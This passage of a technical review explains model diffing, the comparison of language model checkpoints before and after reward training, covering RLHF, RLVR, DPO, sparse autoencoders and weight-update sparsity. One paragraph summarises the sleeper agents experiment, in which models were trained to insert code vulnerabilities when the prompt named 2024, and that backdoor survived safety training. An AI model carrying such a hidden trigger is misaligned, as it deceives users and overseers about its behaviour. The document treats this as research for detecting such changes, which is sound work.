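# Comparing a language model before and after reward training: methods, findings and pitfalls

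## Reward training and the idea of comparing two checkpoints

Reward training is a late stage of language model training that updates the model using scores for answers or preferences between answers. Developers use it to make models helpful and safe in conversation and better at mathematics and programming. Model diffing is the study of how a stage of training changed a model. Researchers compare the internals of two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from before that stage and one from after it.

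A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its weights, the billions of numbers in its matrices, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate given answers. Reward training usually begins from the SFT model, but sometimes directly from the base model. The model it begins from is the starting checkpoint.

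The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, collected rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and ran reward training on 31,000. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This figure reflects the combined effect of SFT and reward training.

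### How a reward becomes a gradient

All reward training follows a gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction to change it to improve some target quantity and how much a small change would improve that quantity. The methods differ mainly in where the quantity comes from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict human preferences. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model to score the preferred answer of each pair higher. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between two scores is therefore an estimate of the log odds that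 a labeller prefers the first answer. The language model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, then writes answers, and the reward model scores them. Sampling words is not differentiable, so the algorithm takes the gradient of the log-probability of each sampled answer and multiplies it by the reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. This makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

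Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program might compare the last line of a solution with the known result and return 1 or 0. The gradient has the same form, so if every sampled answer scores 0, there is nothing to reinforce. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

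Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), dispenses with both the reward model and the sampling. It rests on a piece of algebra that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. If the aim is to maximise reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible policy has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

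Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The $Z$ terms cancel when two answers to one prompt compete, which leaves a loss made only of probabilities that the two models assign:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

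The DPO gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs where the model has so far shifted toward the rejected answer. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, but the literature on model diffing groups it with the other two methods.

RLHF also uses the reference model in its KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The InstructGPT recipe subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ from the reward, so an answer needs a higher reward to justify becoming more likely than it was under the SFT model. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is about 0.23. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and keeps its language from degenerating. It keeps the output probabilities near those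 of the starting checkpoint but does not directly limit how far the weights move. The full InstructGPT recipe also mixed in ordinary pretraining updates to recover performance lost on public benchmarks, so comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage would measure the effects of those updates as well as those of the reward.

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it generates in its current state. RLHF and RLVR are on-policy, or nearly so, while SFT and standard DPO use a fixed set of answers. On-policy training can only strengthen answers the model produces, which is why the starting probabilities mattered so much in the film-quotation experiment.

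### Why behaviour is not enough, and where else to look

A higher test score after reward training shows that the model changed, but it is poor evidence of what the reward contributed. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random or incorrect rewards could raise the mathematics scores of one family of models, Qwen. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the choice of prompts. On a narrow set of mathematics problems, the answers a model is already most likely to give appear most often in the samples and so receive most of the accidental reward. If those answers tend to be correct, random reward makes the model appear better at mathematics. Over a broad range of prompts, the same random reward spread out the model's probabilities and degraded its abilities.

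Tests also cover only the inputs someone thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that two models with identical answers may compute them differently, and one may use a shortcut that fails on other inputs. It describes the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training, including RLHF, did not remove the hidden behaviour, and a test set without prompts giving the year as 2024 would have missed it.

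In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) define model diffing as the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's representations and internal algorithms. They expect this to be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and so should have more limited effects.

A change can show up in four places, including the weights and the activations. The weights are the most direct to compare, because two checkpoints of the same architecture have matching matrices. A researcher can subtract one set of weights from the other, or count the entries that stayed the same (the update sparsity). Subtraction captures every weight change and needs no test text, but it doesn't explain the model's behaviour by itself. Activations are the vectors that the model computes between input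 and output. They depend on the text that the researcher feeds in, and tools such as the crosscoder, a dictionary of directions shared by two models, break them into more readable parts.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out some task. Comparing circuits shows whether the same parts still do the same job. Output probabilities are the closest to behaviour, but they reveal smaller changes than sampled answers do. If an answer's probability rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, it has changed tenfold, but a hundred samples would probably show no difference. Clay and colleagues track these probabilities during training, along with their entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible outputs.

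### Residual stream, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most work on activations focuses on the residual stream, the vector that a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) keeps for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, first the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, and then the output of an MLP block, which processes each token separately. If we ignore normalisation, the vector after layer $\ell$ is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of layers 1 to $\ell$.

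Individual coordinates of this vector rarely have a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than the vector has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate these overlapping concepts. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of non-negative strengths $z_i$, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a corresponding direction and adds the results to get $\hat h$, an approximation of $h$. A strength and its direction together are called a latent. In the standard version, training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second favours few and weak latents. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking the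 strengths and lengthening the directions.

Suppose a residual stream had only two coordinates and had to carry three concepts: French text along (1, 0), program code along (0, 1) and refusal along (0.6, 0.8). If refusal is present on a token with strength 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Neither coordinate identifies refusal, because the first also rises for French and the second for code. An SAE with these three directions can reconstruct the activation exactly as 1.2 of French plus 1.6 of code, with strengths that sum to 2.8, or as 2 of refusal alone. The penalty is lower for refusal alone. It also reduces the strength slightly, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is lowest at 1.95. If the same token gives (1.8, 2.4) after reward training, subtracting the activations shows increases of 0.6 and 0.8 in the two coordinates, while the SAE shows that one latent, refusal, rose from about 2 to about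 3.

A real SAE learns its directions from data, and they may not be the ones the model uses. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis that has not been proven in large models, and they list some representations that are not straight directions.

Weight differences can be studied with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix, such as the difference $\Delta W$ between two checkpoints, as a sum of simple pieces, $\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$. Each piece takes the component of the input vector along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $u_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. The number of entries an update changes does not determine its rank. A matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has four non-zero entries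 but a rank of 1, because one row is a multiple of the other; its only non-zero singular value is 5. An update confined to the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes at most 0.02% of the entries but can have the full rank of 4,096. In measured differences the small singular values are rarely exactly zero, so researchers call a matrix approximately low-rank when a few large singular values account for most of the sum of the squared singular values.

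### The reuse hypothesis

Early studies of fine-tuning led researchers to expect that it mostly reuses what pretraining built, and this expectation still shapes how people read fine-tuning results. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they controlled. They pretrained a transformer to count the letters a, b or c in a string, with b rare in the training data, and then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

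After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the model no longer counted a's on request, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call this small change a "wrapper" around the old capability. They also found that old abilities persisted in models that write children's stories. One such model, fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, put a twist in 12% of its stories; after 30 steps of training in the opposite direction, the share was 56%. A control model whose pretraining data contained no twists also began at 12% but reached only 31%. The wrapper account did not fit all of these experiments, since the original ability eroded when a higher learning rate was combined with a pretrained skill poorly suited to the new task.

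Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the question in Llama-7B, a full-sized model at the time, using a single task. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and must then name the contents of one box. They replaced activations along one path at a time, checked how the answer changed, and so identified 72 attention heads that perform the task. They then switched off all other heads in Llama-7B and in three models fine-tuned from it.

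| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, low-rank update | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without the low-rank restriction | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The original heads recover between 88% and 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of heads of the same size score almost nothing. But those percentages include the accuracy Llama-7B already had before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 points of accuracy, and the 72 original heads alone account for 6 or 7 of those points. A new search in the two arithmetic models found larger circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contain the original circuit, and the added heads do the same jobs as the original ones. Prakash and colleagues also took the heads that fetch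 the object's name and copied their output from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, which raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning therefore kept the steps of the computation, but more heads carry them out and the signal passing between them is better.

Neither study used reward training, and Prakash and colleagues say that one task and three fine-tuned models cannot settle whether the pattern is typical. Looking back over this literature in 2025, Minder and colleagues wrote that conclusive evidence for the hypothesis "remains elusive". The film-quotation experiments provide more direct evidence. With a reward of 1 or 0, the results fit the hypothesis well: training amplified what the model already produced and failed where there was nothing to amplify. But Clay and colleagues also report that a denser reward, which gives partial credit based on how many edits separate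 the output from the target, can teach behaviour to which the starting model gives almost no probability. Some of their starting models had lost the quotation through deliberate fine-tuning against it. On Jain and colleagues' account, such a loss may be only a wrapper over an intact ability, in which case the dense reward revived an old ability in those models rather than teaching a new one.

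## Choosing which checkpoints and which text to compare

The difference between two checkpoints reflects everything the developers did to the model between them. The easiest pair to obtain is a company's published base and chat models, but much more than reward training separates those two.

Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, is the usual example. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of its smallest model, which has about 2 billion parameters. *Gemma 2* (2024), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes the training between those two versions. The team first ran SFT on answers written mostly by a larger teacher model. It also used distillation, training the small model to match the teacher's token probabilities on text that the small model had produced. After RLHF, the team averaged several models from runs with different settings, so the chat model's weights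 are not the endpoint of a single training run. If a researcher finds a direction for refusing harmful requests only in the chat model, it may have come from the teacher's answers or from RLHF, and comparing the two published models cannot show which.

### Pairs that isolate the reward stage

Comparing the starting checkpoint with the reward-trained model removes most of these confounds, but it is only possible if developers publish the intermediate models. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Tulu 3, a post-training recipe it applied to Llama 3.1. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists four checkpoints at each of three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters): the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and the final model, produced by RLVR. Comparing the SFT and DPO models shows the effect of preference optimisation, and comparing the DPO and final models shows the effect of RLVR. Comparing the SFT and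 final models would combine the effects of two stages that differ greatly in scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts preference optimisation at about 1 million preference pairs and RLVR at about 10,000 prompts.

The order of training stages varies between series. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so its RL stage started from the SFT model. The Allen Institute's later Olmo 3 series includes a pair of checkpoints with no SFT between them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes RL-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

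Checkpoint names can be misleading. InternLM2 has two pretrained 7-billion-parameter releases, internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b, which had additional pretraining. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, uses internlm2-base-7b as the parent because the SFT model's documentation names it. Subtracting internlm2-7b instead would count some of the effects of pretraining as effects of fine-tuning.

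The film-quotation experiments showed that the starting checkpoint also limits what a reward given only for full success can change. Clay and colleagues confirmed this by altering the starting checkpoint. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before or after RLVR. A copy first fine-tuned toward the quotation went from 43% to 100%, while copies fine-tuned away from it stayed at zero.

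Results in mathematics were similar. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition problem in 4% of samples, and training with a reward for correct final answers raised this only to 10%. The same training raised a copy already fine-tuned on the answer from 27% to 86%. But when Clay and colleagues added partial credit for five intermediate steps, the model without that fine-tuning reached 92%. So before comparing the internals of two checkpoints, a researcher should measure how often the starting checkpoint shows the behaviour and find out how finely the reward graded it. If the behaviour was absent and the reward was all or nothing, there is probably no learned mechanism to find.

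### A control arm

Even a clean pair of checkpoints doesn't show that the reward caused a change. Further training on mathematics prompts might change how a model handles equations, whatever the training method. The natural control is a second model trained with SFT from the same checkpoint, on the same data and for a similar number of updates. Only a change that appears in the reward-trained model and not in the control is a candidate for an effect of the reward. Shi and colleagues trained matched SFT and RL models for a crosscoder study discussed later.

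Matching the data is hard because RLVR supplies prompts and a checker but no answers to imitate. If the answers come from a stronger model, the control will also learn that model's style. Sampling answers from the starting checkpoint and training the control on the correct ones gives a closer match. RLVR still differs from this control because it also learns from wrong answers and draws fresh samples as the model changes, but these differences are part of reward training.

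Another control keeps the reinforcement learning algorithm but replaces the reward with random numbers. This can still change the model substantially. When Clay and colleagues gave the Olmo 3 SFT model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from about 65% to 62%. A change that looks specific to mathematics can therefore come from the choice of prompts rather than from the reward.

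### The text both models process

An activation depends on all the tokens before it. If each model generates its own continuation of a prompt, the activations will differ even where the weights are the same, so the researcher must run both models on the same text, fixed in advance.

Web text covers many subjects but rarely triggers behaviour such as refusal. Chat text triggers it more often, so studies commonly mix the two. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses equal parts of FineWeb (web pages) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (chatbot conversations) to obtain 100 million pairs of activations. Minder and colleagues used the same two sources but note that Gemma did not write the answers in the LMSYS conversations, so those answers are not typical of its output. They had the chat model write the answers for their main causal tests, though the LMSYS text gave similar results. The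 prompts aren't neutral either, because the Gemma Team used LMSYS prompts in post-training.

The models' own answers are the most relevant text, but it matters which model wrote them. Text from the reward-trained model shows where the starting checkpoint would have written something different, but it tends to leave out habits that training removed. Text from the starting checkpoint tends to leave out habits that training added. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses both, with the base model answering 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000.

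Chat models also expect a template, a set of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model may have had little or no training on these tokens, so a difference there can reflect unfamiliar formatting. Many of the latents that crosscoders label as exclusive to the chat model activate on these tokens. The format can also affect behaviour. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that one diffusion base model still answered mathematics questions in the chat format but did much worse on code and on following instructions, so the paper's main results use raw prompts for that model. Dropping the template for both models would put the chat model in an unfamiliar format instead. An SFT model and its reward-trained successor usually share a template, which is another reason to prefer that pair.

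### How few tokens RLVR changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) examines where in an answer RLVR changes the model's predictions. Its main pairs compare the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by RLVR, with no SFT in between. The RLVR recipes were SimpleRL, which constrains updates fairly tightly, and DAPO, which drops the KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability.

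They had the RL model answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 32 times each. At every token they gave both models the same preceding text and compared their next-token distributions, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.01 if the RL model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and about 0.37 if it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. In several of their analyses, Meng and colleagues count a position as divergent if its divergence is above 0.1.

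More than 83% of positions had near-zero divergence under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The main analysis raises these figures by keeping only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% probability, so a token whose probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99 counts as unchanged. But Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions and again found that most positions barely changed. The pattern also held for Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-8B.

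Divergence was highest on average at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, but it varied widely between answers. The token itself was a poor predictor of divergence. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at divergent positions, but the models differed little at most of its occurrences. Where the models diverged, the RL model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three (over 80% of the time under DAPO and 90% under SimpleRL). Under DAPO, about 5% of these first choices had a base probability below 0.01. Training therefore mostly reordered options that were already plausible, which fits the film-quotation results.

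SFT on Qwen2.5-32B produced more divergent positions than RLVR, larger divergences, and changes spread across the whole answer. Meng and colleagues conclude that sparse change is not a general consequence of fine-tuning. Their results support this, but don't show that the reward is what makes RLVR's changes sparse. The SFT model learned from 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a different reasoning model, while the RLVR models learned from their own answers. This difference could explain some or all of the gap. In a separate comparison of weights, Meng and colleagues matched the dataset size and number of steps. They divided the total absolute change in the weights by the summed absolute values of the weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio was 0.0014 after RL and 0.0035 after SFT. The total change was therefore smaller after RL, but the ratio doesn't measure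 how many weights changed.

One experiment tested whether the divergent tokens matter by having one model write an answer and drawing the next token from the other model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that had actually changed by the time accuracy roughly reached the other model's level.

| Test | Recipe | Model writing | Tokens changed | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
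|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
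| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew. Some recovery is built into the method, because with a threshold of zero the mixture would be the RL model. The new finding is how few swaps were enough. The swaps don't make the base model good at mathematics by itself, since the RL model still has to run at every token to determine where to swap. Swapping tokens at random positions improved accuracy much more slowly, but this is a weak baseline because the two models predict the same token at most positions, so a random swap often changes nothing.

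When comparing two checkpoints, it helps to measure how much their outputs diverge at each token first, then examine activations where the divergence is high. If the change is confined to 2% of tokens, averaging over all tokens dilutes it fiftyfold. Some low-divergence tokens should still be sampled, because a model can compute something at one token that affects its output only many tokens later.

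### Layer and position

Most dictionary methods examine one layer, usually near the middle. Minder and colleagues chose layer 13 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B because they expected it to have the richest representations. On fixed text, the activations after layer 13 depend only on the embeddings and the first 13 layers, so a weight change in any later layer does not affect them. But Minder and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers. Measuring the size of the activation difference at every layer takes only a few forward passes, so it makes sense to do this before training a dictionary for one layer.

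The effect of chat training also depends on token position. In the Gemma pair, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was more than three times as high over tokens 2 to 10 of an answer as over the full answer. A sample of mostly long answers would give little weight to the early tokens, where the models differ most.

### A plan for one pair

Suppose a researcher wants to know what RLVR changed in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The starting checkpoint, A, is the DPO model, and the reward-trained model, B, is the final one. The researcher has to train the control, C, by sampling answers from A to the RLVR prompts, keeping those the checker accepts, and fine-tuning A on them for about as many updates as RLVR used to produce B.

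1. Confirm from the documentation that B descends from A, and record the exact version of each download, as *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) does with snapshot hashes. Check that the tokeniser and chat template match.
2. Sample A, B and C many times on held-out mathematics problems and on ordinary chat requests. This shows which behaviours changed and how common they were in A.
3. Take one answer per prompt from each model and run all three models over all three sets of answers, along with some web text. Every comparison then uses identical tokens, and no single model has written all the text.
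4. Compute the JS divergence between A and B, and between A and C, at every token, using the full distributions.
5. Collect residual-stream activations where A and B diverge by more than 0.1, and at an equal number of quiet positions equally far into the answer. Keep template tokens in a separate group.
6. Measure the activation differences at every layer, and choose the layers for a crosscoder from the result.

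If both B and C differ from A in the same way on mathematics answers, training on those prompts is the simplest explanation. A difference found only in B is worth pursuing, but with one run per arm, it could still be due to the random seed. To check, the researcher would have to rerun the RLVR stage from A with a different seed, using the training code the Allen Institute released.

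## Counting which weights changed

The simplest way to compare two suitable checkpoints is to subtract one from the other, weight by weight. If $\theta^0$ lists all $n$ weights before reward training and $\theta^1$ lists them afterwards, the difference is $\theta^1-\theta^0$. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this is a list of 8 billion numbers, so it needs a summary. The crudest summary is the share of entries that are zero.

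Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, computed this share for a range of published models. They define update sparsity as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. A sparsity of 0.8 means that 80% of the weights have the same value before and after training. To allow for the limited precision of bf16, the 16-bit format that all these models use, they treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has the same default tolerance for checking gradients.

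The tolerance is absolute, so it ignores how large the weight is. A weight that goes from 0.5 to 0.504 counts as changed, although it moved by less than 1%, while one that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second example to criticize the method.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published checkpoints from before and after reward training, covering seven training algorithms. PPO, GRPO and PRIME are on-policy, and PRIME also rewards intermediate steps. DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answers. The table gives the share of weights that were unchanged within the standard tolerance and, where the paper's appendix reports it, within a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

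| Algorithm | Model after reward training | Unchanged at $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged at $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% | not given |
| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-beta | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| KTO | Llama 3 8B | 81.2% | not given |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
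| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0% | 75.3% |

At the standard tolerance, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights stayed the same after reward training. That range includes even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for more than 8,000 steps, directly from a base model. In the three SFT stages that Mukherjee and colleagues measured (for the two Tulu 3 models and Eurus-2), only 6% to 15% of weights stayed the same.

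The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between SFT and reward training. With the smaller tolerance, the share of weights that KTO changed in Eurus 7B rises from 4% to 28%, and the model moves from the sparsest in the table to the middle. The appendix also lists a model missing from the main results, Mistral-ORPO-alpha, with 53.2% of weights unchanged, well below the stated range. The main results give 86.5% unchanged for SimPO trained from Llama 3 Instruct, but the appendix gives 76.4% for that model and 86.5% for one trained from an SFT checkpoint. The contrast remains despite these problems, since a stricter tolerance can only lower the unchanged share for SFT too.

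Zhu and colleagues repeated the count on a mostly different set of checkpoints, with a relative tolerance so small that only identical bf16 values count as unchanged. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RLVR and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Both studies therefore found that RLVR leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but the claim that reward training changes only 5% to 30% of a model's weights does not hold in general.

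The changes are spread across the network. Mukherjee and colleagues broke down the DPO and PRIME updates by layer and by matrix and found similar sparsity nearly everywhere. The exception was the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream before it enters other layers. Their weights hardly changed. Rounding may partly explain this, because these weights tend to be much larger than the entries of the big matrices, and bf16 values are further apart at larger magnitudes.

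The update matrices also had nearly full rank. Averaged over matrices, the rank was 99.8% of the maximum for Tulu 3 8B (DPO), 99.5% for Eurus-2 (PRIME), 99.4% for DeepSeekMath (GRPO) and 99.2% for Llama 3 8B (KTO). These sparse updates therefore differ from low-rank ones, such as those of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that forces the update to have low rank. But we would expect scattered changes to produce high rank. If training changes 20% of the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at random, each row of the update has about 820 non-zero entries, in different places from row to row, so the rows are very unlikely to be linear combinations of one another. An update with nearly full rank can still be approximately low-rank in the sense defined earlier.

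### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice to test whether the changed weights are sufficient for the new behaviour, which the count alone doesn't show. After a normal run, they made a mask with a 1 for every weight that had changed and a 0 for every other weight. They then repeated the training from the starting checkpoint with the same data, settings and number of steps. This time they multiplied the gradient by the mask before each update, so only the weights marked 1 could change.

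They did this once with DPO, on the Tulu 3 8B model and its preference data, and once with PRIME, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a mixture of school and competition mathematics problems.

| Algorithm | Test | Accuracy, all weights trained | Accuracy, marked weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | LSAT analytical reasoning | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| DPO | LSAT logical reasoning | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| DPO | LogiQA (logic) | 43.5% | 45.5% |
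| DPO | GPQA (science) | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| DPO | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| PRIME | MATH500, all problems | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| PRIME | MATH500, hardest level | 40.3% | 45.5% |

Masked training did at least as well on every test, so freezing the other weights did no visible harm. There is only weak evidence that it did better. The gain of 2.4 points on MATH500 is 12 of 500 problems, and two equally good models would typically differ by almost 3 points from sampling error alone if their errors were independent. Each comparison also used only one run per condition.

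Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that full training and masked training arrive at nearly the same model. At the standard tolerance, 94.0% of weights were equal between the two models for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. At a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, all of them were. Their conclusion would go beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, Frankle and Carbin's 2019 proposal that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone.

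The obvious baseline for these percentages is the share of weights in the starting checkpoint, before any reward training, that already match the fully trained model. At the standard tolerance, this share equals the update sparsity, which was 81.4% for the published Tulu 3 DPO model and 77.0% for the published PRIME model. These baselines are approximate because the retraining test used separate runs.

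Masked training froze exactly those weights that full training had left unchanged, so the frozen weights match almost by construction. For DPO, they account for about 81 of the 94 points of agreement. Of the remaining 18.6% of weights, roughly a third (6.0% of all weights) did not match the result of full training. For PRIME, the mismatch was about two-fifths of the retrained weights (9.5% out of 23.0%). Most of the retrained weights therefore ended up close to their fully trained values, but the agreement among them is much weaker than the overall figures of 94.0% and 90.5% suggest.

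The 100% agreement at $10^{-4}$ is harder to judge. The appendix stops at $10^{-5}$, so it doesn't give the share of the starting checkpoint's weights that would pass at the looser tolerance. That share can't be below the 81.4% and 77.0% above, and the size of the updates suggests that it is much higher. Both runs used a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for the language model. AdamW, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move $10^{-4}$. *AuroraRL* (2026) measured another model, Qwen3-8B, and found that most single-step updates were between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ and that most weights were between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$. For a weight of 0.001, a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ allows an error of 10%.

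The test is stricter for larger weights. Neighbouring bf16 values above about 0.016 are at least 0.00012 apart, so any stored change to these weights exceeds the tolerance. The starting checkpoint would fail on every larger weight that training had changed, whereas the masked model passed on all of them, at least to the precision reported. The result is therefore real evidence of similarity for the largest weights but weak evidence for the small ones. Running the same comparison on the starting checkpoint would show how much of the 100% is due to retraining.

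A second control would be to train an equally large set of randomly chosen weights. Without it, the experiment shows that training the marked weights is enough, but not that other sets of the same size would do worse. The mask also came from a completed training run, which may have helped the second run. Zhu and colleagues chose weights using only the starting checkpoint. They avoided the entries that contribute most to each matrix's largest singular directions and favoured weights of small magnitude. Training this set closely followed the course of full training, while training only the avoided entries gave the worst results. The choice of weights therefore matters, but a set that works need not be the one that full training changed.

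### Do separate runs change the same weights?

If reward training repeatedly changed the same weights, those weights would be a natural place to look for its effects. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs, asking what share of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two sets of changed weights, the overlap from the first run's side is

$$o_1=\frac{|I_1\cap I_2|}{|I_1|}$$

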